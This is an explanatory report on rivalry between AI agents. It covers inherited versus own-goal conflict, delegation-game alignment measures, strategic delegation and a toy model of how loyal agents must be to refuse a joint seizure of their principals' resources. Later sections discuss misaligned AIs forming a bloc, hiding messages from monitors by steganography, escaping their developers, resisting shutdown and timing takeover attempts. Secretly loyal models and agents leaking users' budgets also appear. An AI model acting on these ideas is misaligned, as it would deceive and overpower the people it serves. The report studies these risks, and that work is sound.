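# Rivalry between AI agents: conflict inherited from human principals and conflict from the agents' own goals

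## Two sources of conflict between AI agents

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions for someone, such as placing orders, negotiating a lease or trading shares. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that groups of advanced agents are still fairly rare but already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to military commanders. As more people and organisations use agents, the agents will meet more often, and some meetings will be hostile. The hostility can come from rivalry between the people or organisations behind the agents, or from the agents' own goals, whatever those people or organisations want.

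Two makers of electric motors might each use an AI agent to buy copper wire. If a dealer auctions a single lot, the agents bid against each other until one reaches its limit. If the firms then merge, one order replaces two, both agents receive it, and the bidding stops, because the agents' only source of conflict was their firms' need for the same wire.

Two other motor makers also use purchasing agents. Their engineers trained each agent on a score that rose with every tonne it bought through its own account, and each agent now tries to buy more wire even when its firm has enough. These firms also merge, but their agents keep outbidding each other for the next lot, and the merged firm pays the inflated price.

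In both stories each firm is a *principal*, the person, firm or state on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent is *aligned*, or loyal, if it pursues what its principal wants, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else. The motor makers' agents in the first story are in *inherited conflict*, which exists only because they loyally serve opposed principals. The tonnage-buying agents are in *own-goal conflict*, meaning that their own objectives clash, whatever their principals want. An agent's goal here means only the outcomes its choices favour across a range of circumstances, and the term implies nothing about feelings.

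In these examples, conflict means any opposition between aims, so an ordinary auction counts. Hammond and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a wasteful outcome where an alternative would have been better for some parties and worse for none. Agents that are loyal to their principals can cause this kind of waste too. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars that must choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car may take the motorway when its passenger would rather see the sea, which is a failure of control. But both cars may also follow their passengers' wishes, take the same road and cause a traffic jam. The researchers assign the agents and the principals separate payoffs for the same actions, which allows them to formally measure how closely an agent is aligned with its principal.

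Loyalty is also narrower than good conduct. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models that acted for a principal while an opponent tried to draw out private information. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints, a kind of candour that helps the other side. To measure leakage, the researchers had another model, which had never seen the private file, reconstruct what it could from each reply. A judge then scored how much of the protected information had been revealed, giving more weight to more damaging items. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, scored about 58% for progress on its task and 37% for leakage.

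*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the term *agency loss* for the gap between the outcome a principal intended and what the system does. An agent that leaks its user's budget to the landlord's side causes agency loss, but it need not have a goal that competes with the user's. The model may misjudge what to keep private, or it may have a trained habit of answering whoever asks. The leak makes the negotiation smoother because the landlord's side gets what it wanted. A lack of conflict between agents whose principals are rivals is therefore weak evidence that the agents are loyal.

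### The reconciliation test

The mergers provide a general test of where a conflict between agents comes from. If the conflict ends when the principals resolve their dispute and the agents are otherwise unchanged, the agents had inherited it, and if it continues, it comes from the agents' own goals. The result may well be partial. For example, if the bids fell after the merger but stayed above what a single buyer would have paid, some of the conflict came from the firms and some from the agents.

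The test needs two precautions. The agents must learn of the reconciliation and receive instructions that reflect it, since an agent that bids on last month's order may be out of date. The tester must also rule out *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples). One copy learned the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned from examples of Indian practice to pull over to the left. The fine-tuned pair failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the untuned models.

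Both tuned models were meant to let the ambulance through. Merging their principals would not have cleared the road, and a tester who saw only the blocked road would wrongly diagnose own-goal conflict. Communication distinguishes failed coordination from own-goal conflict. If agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because none gains by lying. A channel for such announcements should therefore clear the road if the agents use it. It would do little for the tonnage-buying agents, because each scores higher if the other's announcement is false or if it ignores the announcement and bids anyway.

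The test also works in reverse, with the principals still opposed but the agents no longer loyal to them. Whether the agents still clash depends on the goals that replace their loyalty. Suppose the agents of the two unmerged motor makers come to favour their own uninterrupted operation above everything else. The firms remain rivals, but neither agent has a reason to fight over copper unless losing an auction would get it switched off. If each agent instead comes to favour acquiring as much copper as possible for its own sake, they clash again, and would do so even if the firms were on good terms.

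Together the two tests give four cases.

| | Agents loyal | Agents not loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **Principals opposed** | Inherited conflict. Two purchasing agents bid for one lot of wire because each firm needs it. | Conflict only if the agents' own goals clash. Two agents that favour uninterrupted operation share out the lots between themselves, while their firms remain rivals. |
| **Principals in agreement** | No conflict of aims, though miscoordination is possible. The merged firm's agents fill one order, but may buy the same quantity twice. | Conflict only if the agents' own goals clash. After the merger, each agent keeps outbidding the other for tonnage on its own account. |

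Hammond and colleagues emphasize the upper left cell, warning that aligning agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Successful alignment passes the firms' conflict on to their agents. The upper right cell is harder to interpret from outside, because an observer would expect the rival firms' agents to be rivals too, even though the firms' conflict no longer gives the agents any reason to oppose each other.

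### Mixed cases

Some agents don't fit neatly into any cell. For example, a purchasing agent may get the wire its firm wants by forging a message from the rival firm that withdraws the rival's bid, which its own firm would reject as a method. This conflict is inherited, because the forgeries would stop if the two firms reconciled, but the agent is only partly aligned. Whether it is loyal depends on how its firm would respond if it knew everything. If the firm would have tolerated the forgery, the agent is loyal and the rival's complaint is with the firm.

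A second complication is that an agent may have an undisclosed principal. Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. That actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, so secret loyalty is a political danger as well as a commercial one. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

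Suppose a copper supplier has planted such a loyalty in one motor maker's purchasing agent, so that the agent bids prices up, and the bidding continues after the motor makers merge. The test points to own-goal conflict if it is applied to the motor makers. But the agent is faithfully serving its real principal, the supplier, and the bidding would stop if the supplier and the merged firm settled their differences. One therefore has to apply the test to the principals the agents actually serve, who may be hard to identify. According to Kwon and colleagues, developers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and auditors who can only question the model from outside fail to detect them. They also cite a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive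 queries. This habit shows deference to a particular person, but does not by itself show that anyone planted it.

Training can also turn a principal's rivalry into the agent's own. For example, a motor maker that wants cheap wire might train its agent in thousands of simulated auctions and reward it each time the other firm's agent gets less. The agent may develop a tendency to make that particular opponent lose, and the tendency may persist after the agent stops following the firm's orders. This is own-goal conflict by the reconciliation test, which depends on what sustains a conflict now, regardless of how it began.

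Hammond and colleagues suggest that selecting systems by their performance relative to other agents could favour spiteful or aggressive dispositions, because one agent's loss becomes another's gain. Their support comes from an analogy with human evolution and from theoretical work, which makes the possibility worth taking seriously but falls well short of showing that commercial training produces agents with lasting enemies. This case is distinctive among the four because training has given a disloyal agent its former principal's rivalry. Other disloyal agents may also come into conflict, but their conflicts would match those between their former principals only by accident.

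### One failure or several

The table treats both agents in a cell alike, but in practice one agent may become disloyal while the other stays loyal. If only one motor maker's agent starts pursuing tonnage for its own sake, the other firm's agent may notice the strange bids and, because it is still loyal, report them or exploit them for its firm.

Several agents may also become misaligned independently. One might pursue tonnage, another uninterrupted operation, and a third whatever its last batch of user ratings rewarded. Their goals would have no particular relation to one another, so some would conflict and others would be compatible. The agents could then form alliances that don't follow the boundaries between their firms.

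In the remaining pattern, *correlated failure*, several agents become misaligned together and in similar ways because developers built or trained them alike. Hammond and colleagues think the conditions for it are likely. Leading models are so expensive to build that few developers make them, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models and share their faults, though the researchers acknowledge that newer developers have begun to build strong models more cheaply. Even models from competing developers overlap in their training data, and developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote.

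Researchers and commenters disagree about how far this likeness extends to loyalty. In the discussion under his post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, written when GPT-3 was a current model, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that we should never expect aligned and misaligned advanced systems to exist side by side. A commenter replied that systems with the same algorithms may still be fine-tuned on different data, and that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, adapting it to a task directs it to that task without changing its underlying aim. Neither had an experiment to settle the question. The ambulance simulations give the commenter some support, since a little fine-tuning was enough to make copies of one model act in conflicting ways, but the fine-tuning changed a driving convention, so the result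 is not evidence about loyalty.

Agents that fail in the same way may still conflict with each other. Hammond and colleagues distinguish identical goals, such as those of teammates who win or lose together, from symmetric ones, such as those of two contestants who both want the only prize. The tonnage-buying agents have symmetric goals. Even if both firms ran copies of the same file, each copy would try to buy the wire before the other did. The commenter made the same objection to Hubinger, that exact copies can fight over *indexical* preferences, whose content depends on who holds them, as "I get the wire" does. If both copies instead want an outcome that does not refer to either of them, such as an automated system always controlling the purchasing budget, they have nothing to fight over and some reason to help each other. They could then form a *bloc*, a coalition of AI agents that acts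 against the interests of humans, including the agents' own principals.

### What a count of competing AIs leaves out

Many people take some comfort in the idea that several powerful AIs with rival owners will restrain one another. Whether that comfort is justified depends on two questions. The first is which kind of division between agents survives if the agents stop being loyal. The second is whether, while they stay loyal, their rivalry protects humanity or only the *factions* they serve. A faction is a group of people, such as a firm, a state or a ruling circle, whose interests conflict with those of others.

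Suppose twenty motor makers each run a purchasing agent built on the same model, and all the agents stop obeying. If the shared fault makes each agent want tonnage for itself, there are still twenty sides. If it makes them all want automated control of the budget, there may be only one. If the agents ran on unrelated models and failed separately, there could be any number of sides from one to twenty. There are twenty competing AIs in every case, so the number of AIs doesn't determine the number of sides.

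Having many agents is no better a safeguard when the agents remain loyal. Suppose all twenty bid hard and honestly for their firms, and a town lies downstream of the smelter that makes the copper. The town's residents are third parties, meaning that the contest affects them but no agent in it has them as its principal. The bidders check one another's prices but not the smelter's waste, because no firm has asked for that. A twenty-first motor maker with a loyal agent would raise the price of wire without making the river any cleaner.

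## Game theory: when delegated rivalry holds and when it gives way

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It represents each player's aims with *payoffs*, numbers that are higher for outcomes the player prefers. Given payoffs for the agents and their principals, one can work out whether a conflict comes from the principals, and how far the agents' loyalty to them can fall before rival agents would do better by cooperating with each other. The answers depend on the assumed payoffs, which are mostly guesswork for real AI agents.

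### One game for the agents, another for their principals

Sourbut and colleagues call their model a *delegation game*. Agents and principals have separate payoffs, each principal has exactly one agent, and the agents choose every action.

In their example of the two self-driving cars, a car gets a payoff of 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beachfront road. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beachfront road. The passengers have separate payoffs.

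| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other also takes the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if the other goes to the beach. Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they split up. The jam is a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

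The passengers have no conflict, since both do best when the first car takes the beachfront and the second takes the motorway, which gives them 4 and 6. They end up with 2 and 3 because the first car competes for the motorway, which its passenger would rather avoid. This is own-goal conflict. Loyal cars would avoid it because the first could never do better than the beachfront, nor the second than the motorway. If the passengers' payoffs had been the same as the cars', the jam would have been an inherited conflict.

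To measure loyalty, Sourbut and colleagues first deal with the problem that payoff units are arbitrary. Doubling all of a player's payoffs, or adding ten to each, changes none of its choices. They therefore subtract a constant from each player's list of payoffs and divide the list by its overall size, so that two lists match exactly when they express the same preferences. The *individual alignment* of an agent with its principal is then

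IA = 1 − ½ × (distance between the agent's list and the principal's list).

The distance runs from 0 to 2, so an alignment of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones. To find the distance for the cars, one can subtract 3 from every payoff, divide each list by its largest entry (ignoring minus signs) and take the widest gap between two lists for the same outcome. In the order of the table, the first car's list becomes 0, 1, −⅓, −1 and its passenger's becomes −1, 0, 1, 0. The widest gap is 4/3, in the third outcome, which gives an alignment of 1/3. The second car's alignment is 5/6.

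*Collective alignment* measures how far the agents agree with one another. It compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the sum of all the agents' payoffs:

CA = 1 − (average distance between each agent's list and the imaginary agent's list).

The average gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. The cars score 1/3 and the passengers score about 0.63. The passengers' score is below 1 because they share a favourite outcome but rank the others differently.

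Agents can score high on individual alignment and low on collective alignment, as loyal agents of bitter rivals do. A bloc of agents that had turned on their principals would have the reverse, and an observer who measured only how well the agents got along would rate it highly.

The paper's main theorem concerns the principals' loss, meaning the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get. It sets a ceiling on that loss with three parts:

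principals' loss ≤ misalignment + agents' own loss + imbalance.

The first part adds up each agent's misalignment, weighted by how much its principal has at stake. The second is what the agents fail to get for themselves because they make individual mistakes or cannot cooperate. The third arises when the agents' compromises favour a principal who has little at stake over one who has a lot. It disappears if each agent's payoffs are on the same scale relative to its principal's, or if all the agents want the same thing.

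A ceiling guarantees a good result when all three parts are small, but principals can still do well when one of them is large. For example, cooperation between disloyal agents can help their principals, though only by luck. Suppose the cars learned to cooperate perfectly and always took different roads, for a joint payoff of 8. The passengers would get 10 between them from one split and only 6 from the other, but the cars would have no reason to prefer either.

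Perfect loyalty does not guarantee a good outcome for the principals either. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual betrayal. Two loyal and fully competent agents betray each other, and with suitable payoffs their principals lose almost everything they could have had. This can happen even when the principals' interests almost coincide. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a sum and both receive roughly the lower one, with a small bonus for whoever named less. Each keeps undercutting the other until both get next to nothing.

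The researchers also simulated randomly generated games, varying four measures one at a time: the two kinds of alignment, individual capability (how close an agent comes to its best reply) and collective capability (how much of the loss from selfish play the agents avoid). They held the other three at 0.9 and ran 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games, and low collective alignment limited the principals' payoff even when the other measures were high. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, but the theorem's upper limit on losses was further above the actual losses in those larger games.

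These results show that the theorem's ceiling is informative, but they are weak evidence about real agents. The researchers chose each game's degree of alignment, so principals predictably did better with better-aligned agents. In a further test, they found that alignment was much easier than capability to estimate from samples of play. But the samples included the agents' payoffs, which would be the hardest thing to find out about an AI system whose loyalty was in doubt.

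The theorem has a more serious gap for anyone who hopes that rivalry between agents will protect people in general. It includes only the principals' payoffs, so it leaves out harm to third parties, such as the town downstream of the copper smelter. One could add the town as a principal, but every principal in a delegation game has an agent, and the town may not have one.

### Giving an agent a fiercer goal

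In a delegation game, the agents' goals are fixed at the start. If a principal can choose its agent's goal, it may do best to choose one that differs from its own. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers made the argument for firms in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) developed it for owners who pay their managers partly for profit and partly for sales revenue. The owners set the pay schemes first, and the managers, who know each other's schemes, then decide how much to produce.

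For example, suppose two firms sell identical copper wire. The price is 60 minus the total number of tonnes they sell, and each tonne costs 30 to make. If both managers pursue profit, each makes 10 tonnes. The price is then 40, and each firm earns a profit of 10 per tonne, or 100 in total.

Now suppose each owner gives profit a weight of 0.8 and revenue a weight of 0.2. Since costs reduce profit but not revenue, the manager behaves as if a tonne cost only 24. Each firm makes 12 tonnes, the price falls to 36, and profit falls to 72. The owners still have a reason to do this, as one firm's profits show:

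| | Rival's manager pursues profit | Rival's manager has the mixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Own manager pursues profit** | 100 | 64 |
| **Own manager has the mixed goal** | 112 | 72 |

An owner earns more by choosing the mixed goal, whatever the rival does. A manager known to care about sales will produce a lot, so the rival's manager produces less to keep the price from falling too far. But when both owners choose the mixed goal, neither manager cuts back, and both firms earn less than they would if their managers pursued only profit. The buyers get 24 tonnes at 36 instead of 20 at 40. The difference between what the wire is worth to them and what they pay rises by 88, more than the 56 the two firms lose together.

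This strategy works only if the rival knows about the more aggressive goal. If one owner secretly changed the manager's pay, the rival would keep making 10 tonnes, the owner's firm would make 13, and the firm's profit would fall from 100 to 91. Fershtman and Judd suggest that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings. A firm that gave an AI agent an aggressive goal would likewise need to disclose the goal convincingly or let the agent build a reputation.

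The direction of the distortion also depends on how firms compete. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners want less aggressive managers, because a manager known to keep prices high encourages the rival to raise its own. Both firms then earn more, and buyers pay higher prices. As the number of firms grows, the distortion fades and managers return to pursuing profit.

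In strategic delegation, owners deliberately create conflict that comes from the agents' own goals. If the wire makers merged, the new owner would want 15 tonnes in total, for a profit of 225. But if the two managers kept their mixed goals and went on competing, they would still make 24 tonnes and the merged firm would earn only 144. The owner could easily rewrite a human manager's pay scheme, but an AI agent that had acquired its aggressive goal through training might need retraining, and its owner would have to check that the retraining had worked.

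Buyers gain from the fiercer contest in the first version of the wire market because each firm can take business from its rival only by selling more. Outsiders benefit when rivals compete by offering them something, but lose when rivals compete by destroying things, most clearly in war.

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli apply similar reasoning to countries and their leaders. They define a leader's *political bias* as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country stands to lose. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country would.

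Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take 30 from the loser. On average, a country would gain 15 and lose 25, including the cost of the war, so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader with a bias of 2 counts the gain double, as 30, and so prefers war.

If the other leader is unbiased, a payment can prevent the war. The biased leader, who also counts the payment double, accepts anything above 2.5, and the other country would rather pay up to 10 than fight. The country with the biased leader therefore gains without fighting. But if both leaders have a bias of 2, both want war and no payment can prevent it. Each country then loses 10 on average.

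Jackson and Morelli show that when such payments are possible, at least one country will choose a biased leader. War can follow if countries choose their leaders before they know how rich and powerful the other side is. Two countries that choose fierce leaders may destroy a tenth of their wealth with no benefit to people in neighbouring countries, whereas buyers in the wire market got cheaper wire when both owners chose fierce agents.

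In all these examples the principal knows its agent's goal. *Delegating War* drops that assumption in a model of proxy wars in which governments offer militias money and a share of political influence in return for fighting. When the governments cannot tell how far the militias' ideologies differ from their own, the militias receive less money but keep more political independence. A principal's doubt about its agent's loyalty can therefore leave the agent freer to act on its own aims.

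### How loyal do the agents have to be?

The models so far leave out the possibility that rival agents could cooperate against their principals. The following model, made for this report, illustrates that possibility with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Two rival principals each have one agent. The principals either are in a *contest*, worth 2 to each of them, or have reached a *settlement*, worth 5 to each. The agents get nothing for themselves from either outcome. In both cases, the agents can instead carry out a *joint seizure*, taking what the principals were competing for and using it for their own purposes. Seizure works only if both agents take part, and it gives each agent 4 and each principal 0.

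Each agent has a *loyalty weight*, L, between 0 and 1. It values an outcome at L times its principal's payoff plus (1 − L) times its own.

| Outcome | Each principal's payoff | Each agent's own payoff | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 2 | 0 | 2L |
| Settlement | 5 | 0 | 5L |
| Joint seizure | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − L) |

An agent prefers the contest to seizure if 2L > 4(1 − L), that is, if L > 2/3. It prefers the settlement to seizure if 5L > 4(1 − L), that is, if L > 4/9. In general, the threshold for L is what the agent gets from seizure, divided by the sum of that amount and what the principal would otherwise get.

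The agents might also fail to peacefully divide what they seize, for instance because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. If they fought over it and ended up with 1 each instead of 4, the thresholds would fall by half or more.

| Loyalty weight an agent needs to refuse seizure | Agents share the spoils (4 each) | Agents fight over the spoils (1 each) |
|---|---|---|
| **Principals in a contest** | above 2/3 | above 1/3 |
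| **Principals have settled** | above 4/9 | above 1/6 |

The table partly answers the question of which division survives a loss of loyalty. As the loyalty weight L falls, inherited conflict fades and conflict from the agents' own goals replaces it as the obstacle to a joint seizure. The contest between the principals matters to an agent only through L, and its value to the agent falls from 2 at full loyalty to 0.6 at L = 0.3. The prospect of a fight over the spoils makes seizure less attractive by 3(1 − L), which rises from 0 at full loyalty to 2.1 at L = 0.3.

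But while the principals are in a contest, conflict between the agents' own goals deters only agents with loyalty weights between 1/3 and 2/3, who would join a seizure only if no fight between the agents followed. An agent with a weight of 0.3 values the contest at 0.6 and a seizure followed by a fight at 0.7, so it would help overthrow the principals even though it expected to fight its accomplice afterwards. Many people hope that agents will be enemies, but these agents would fight each other only after the principals had lost everything.

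Because seizure needs both agents, the more loyal one decides whether it happens. An agent with a weight of 0.3 might propose a peaceful seizure to one with a weight of 0.7, but the second would refuse because it values the contest at 1.4 and seizure at 1.2. One sufficiently loyal agent therefore protects both principals, including the one whose own agent is disloyal.

So it matters whether agents fail separately or together. Suppose each agent has a one in ten chance of falling below the threshold. If the chances are independent, both agents fall below it one time in a hundred. If one shared fault makes both disloyal, both fall below it one time in ten, and the second agent adds no protection.

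More surprisingly, peace between the principals makes seizure less tempting. An agent with a loyalty weight of 0.5 values a contest at 1, a peaceful seizure at 2 and a settlement at 2.5. It would betray a principal in a contest but stay faithful to one that had settled, because a settlement gives the principal more to lose and the agent partly cares about that loss. In this model, keeping rivals hostile to each other in order to keep their AIs divided would make betrayal more likely.

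Settlement may still harm others. If the two wire makers settled by forming a cartel, they would sell 15 tonnes at 45 and earn more than they could by competing. Their agents would have less reason to betray them, but buyers would pay a higher price for less wire. Neither the loyalty model nor a delegation game includes the buyers.

### The assumptions behind the thresholds

The advantage of peace is one of the less robust results because it depends on the assumption that agents gain nothing for themselves from a contest. A contest might bring an agent more computing power, a larger budget or wider permissions, which the agent could value for their own sake. If each agent gained more than 2.4 from the contest, the threshold for refusing a peaceful seizure would drop below 4/9, and the contest would become safer than the settlement. The case for peace could weaken in a similar way if principals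 shut down their unneeded agents after making peace, because the agents would anticipate the shutdown.

The more loyal agent can block a seizure only if the seizure requires every agent. Suppose instead that there are ten agents, any two of which can carry out a seizure, and that each independently has a one in ten chance of being willing. The chance that at least two are willing is about 26%, compared with 1% when there are only two agents and both must agree. Adding agents therefore helps if each one can block a seizure, but if a few can succeed without the rest, it gives them more potential accomplices.

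In the model, seizure is also certain to succeed once both agents try it. Suppose instead that the attempt fails half the time, and that after a failure the contest continues but each agent loses 4, perhaps because its principal shuts it down. On average the agents would then gain nothing for themselves, and their principals would lose the benefit of the contest half the time, so an agent with any loyalty at all would not take part. Principals who can detect and punish an attempt can therefore rely on much less loyal agents, whereas in the basic model, as in a delegation game, they can do nothing once they have handed over control.

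Even when both agents are below the threshold, they may not act, because neither can seize anything alone. Each would act only if it expected the other to join, and if approaching the other is risky, both may carry on serving their principals. Two disloyal agents that cannot communicate safely could therefore look just like two loyal ones. Communication and reliable commitments would have let the two cars avoid their traffic jam, but they would also help disloyal agents organise a seizure.

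A principal might try to prevent this by giving its agent a lasting wish to see the other agent lose. If each agent subtracted three quarters of the other's gain from its own, a peaceful seizure would be worth 1 to each instead of 4, and the thresholds would fall as they do when the agents expect to fight. This would give the principal some protection against a bloc, but the principal might be unable to stop its agent from attacking the rival after the principals had made peace. The wire makers' managers similarly kept overproducing after the merger.

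These fractions are not estimates for any real system. If the agents' own payoff from seizure were 8 instead of 4, the threshold in a contest would rise from 2/3 to 4/5, and nobody knows how to put an AI agent's aims and a company's profits on a common scale. A single loyalty weight is also a simplification. A real agent might be faithful in routine purchasing but unreliable when it faces being switched off, in which case its everyday conduct would be weak evidence of whether it would join a seizure.

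## The arguments about what misaligned agents of rivals would do

In the loyalty model, two disloyal agents could carry out a joint seizure whenever both preferred one. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether real agents could reach such an agreement. Much of the disagreement concerns a proposal that developers who cannot tell whether their AIs are loyal should build several, have them check one another, and reward each for exposing the others. Supporters argue that AIs with no loyalty to humans should have none to each other either, so their plots should fail, but critics expect the AIs to unite anyway.

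Most of these arguments concern superintelligent AIs, which would plan and negotiate far better than people. Both sides rely mainly on analogies and game theory for evidence, so their conclusions depend heavily on their premises.

### The case for a bloc

One argument that rival AIs would form a bloc is that they can bargain with each other much faster and in more detail than with people. Suppose two AIs have unrelated goals, distrust each other and would each like to control something that people control now. Between two meetings with its human supervisors, an AI may have thousands of exchanges with its rival, and either AI can use each exchange to seek better terms. People have few chances to object or make a better offer, so the final division favours the AIs, even though neither cares what happens to the other.

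In one thought experiment, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a tribe whose members know where the minerals are. One clever member offers to guide one nation and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations' envoys meet daily and understand each other's hints, while the tribe member sees them only occasionally and knows little of their history. The envoys use the offer as a threat in their other negotiations until both sides know all about it. The threatened nation then makes a counter-offer that the tribe cannot match, perhaps a trade agreement back home, and the two nations divide the minerals.

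A simple game shows how much this argument depends on communication. Suppose humans and two AIs, A and B, compete for control worth 100 in total, and any two of them can overpower the third. If A and B agree to take 50 each, the humans can offer A 60 and keep 40. B would then get nothing, so it can offer A 70 or offer the humans 50. Whoever is left out can always offer one of the partners a larger share, so no division is stable. Game theorists call this an empty *core*.

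The payoffs in this game favour an alliance between the two AIs no more than an alliance between the humans and one AI. The AIs are more likely to ally with each other only if they are better than the humans at making offers or credible promises. The game also assumes that human support is worth having, which would not be true if either AI could defeat the humans alone. If the humans could easily switch off both AIs, the AIs would have nothing to gain from an alliance.

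Supporters of the argument suggest several ways AIs could come to trust each other's promises. The AIs might read each other's programs to check what each would do. They might jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals and then hand it all their resources, so neither could cheat later. Where people monitor their conversations, the AIs might use *steganography*, which hides a message inside ordinary text.

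The most speculative suggestion is that the AIs could plot without exchanging messages. If two AIs reason in nearly the same way, each might predict the other's choice from its own, as two old friends might invent the same alibi when police question them separately. The AIs would have to know that they reason alike, and reasoning alike could just as well lead both to expect betrayal.

A blunter objection applies to any plan that pits, say, twenty superintelligent AIs against each other. If all twenty do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, a much less intelligent planner would be rash to count on betrayal. Even if the planner has arranged for each AI to gain by betraying the others, the AIs can look for an option the planner missed. For instance, each might estimate how likely the others are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough.

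Their goals would not have to be similar for this to work. As long as the goals are not direct opposites, there is probably some outcome that all the AIs prefer to a fight. Humans could not join on the same terms, because the AIs could predict each other but humans could not predict any of them. If people could reliably predict even one AI, they could make a deal with it and would not need the other nineteen.

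This argument assumes a wide gap in ability. Its supporters concede that weaker AIs might well fail to cooperate, and they do not claim to have proved that stronger ones would succeed. They doubt that weaker AIs could do anything useful enough to matter before stronger ones arrive. Critics answer that systems with narrow abilities could search computer networks for weaknesses and design defences, which would limit what any later AI could do. Under that plan, the rivalry would need to last only for a while.

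Engineers can also make plotting harder by running an AI as a service that answers one request and then forgets it. Such a system would not know who had asked, or whether another AI would ever see its answer. But a purchasing agent that negotiates with the same suppliers for months needs memory, and so do most agents that firms would want to use against a rival's agents.

### What the colonial comparison supports

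People who expect a bloc often point to the European powers, which fought each other for centuries yet divided much of the world between them. Similarly, Russia and Japan were among eight countries whose troops fought in China against the Boxer uprising in 1900, four years before they went to war with each other. A Chinese official who had counted on their rivalry to protect China would have been wrong.

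The history also offers counterexamples. Colonial powers fought many wars over territory, and indigenous peoples took sides in them with very different results. English colonists and their Native allies crushed the Pequot in 1637, while the Cherokee still had their own government almost two centuries later. The choice of allies was one of many reasons for such differences. Playing the colonisers off against each other sometimes delayed a people's losses, but it is hard to find a people that ended up better off.

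The comparison between AIs and colonisers fails in one important respect, because AI developers choose how to train their systems and own or rent the computers those systems run on. Colonised peoples had not built the colonisers, did not own their ships and could not change what the colonisers wanted.

Colonial armies also mostly obeyed their governments. Russian and Japanese troops fought on the same side in 1900 because their governments shared an interest at a third party's expense. The troops were loyal agents of rival principals, so the episode is poor evidence that disloyal agents would unite against their own principals. It better supports the claim that rivalry between loyal agents can leave everyone else unprotected.

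### The case against a bloc

Some writers expect AIs to come into conflict with each other, as people do, with humans on both sides. They point out that misalignment is relative, since an AI loyal to North Korea is misaligned with the United States but not with North Korea. Every person is misaligned with most other people in this sense, yet most people live in peace because courts, contracts and police make cooperation more rewarding than violence. On this view, wars happen when the institutions that normally keep the peace break down, and similar institutions could keep the peace among AIs with different goals.

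This argument assumes that AIs will keep relying on institutions that also protect people, but institutions can keep the peace among the powerful while excluding everyone else. European states signed treaties with each other and maintained a balance of power, but these arrangements did not protect Native American nations. The best reply is that humans would already be part of the institutions AIs relied on. People own almost everything, and an AI that helped to cancel their property rights would weaken the rules that protected its own. How far this would restrain AIs depends on whether they could cancel humans' property rights without weakening their own, and humans are easy to distinguish from AIs.

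An AI that escaped from its developer might offer its services to a hostile state, and a state that feared defeat might accept. Such alliances between AIs and humans would make a single bloc of all AIs less likely, but they would also give a disloyal AI a refuge.

Another argument against a bloc is that the future would resemble a battle royale, in which misaligned AIs would have more to fear from each other than from people. If one AI wants to devote all industry to copper and another wants to devote it to steel, at most one can succeed. Every new AI, including a new version of an old one, is another competitor. If a developer replaces an AI with a version that has slightly different goals, the old AI could lose everything it was pursuing.

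Such an AI must decide when to act. If every surviving AI has an equal chance in the final fight, its overall chance of success is

P ÷ N,

where P is the chance that humanity loses and N is the number of AIs that would then fight over the result. Suppose N starts at 1 and P at 1%. If P doubles every year while N grows by half, then after six years P is 64%, N is about 11, and the overall chance is about 5.6%, so waiting pays. If P grows by half each year while N doubles, the overall chance after six years is only about 0.2%. The AI then does best to attack immediately, even though it will fail 99 times in 100. People would see a series of failed attacks, and each would warn them of the danger.

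Advocates of the battle-royale view also expect AIs to help humans stop whichever AI is closest to winning, as board game players gang up on the leader. That would protect people from one leading AI at a time, but it would give the other AIs no reason to accept limits on themselves. They might also unite against a measure that threatened all of them, such as shutting down the power grid.

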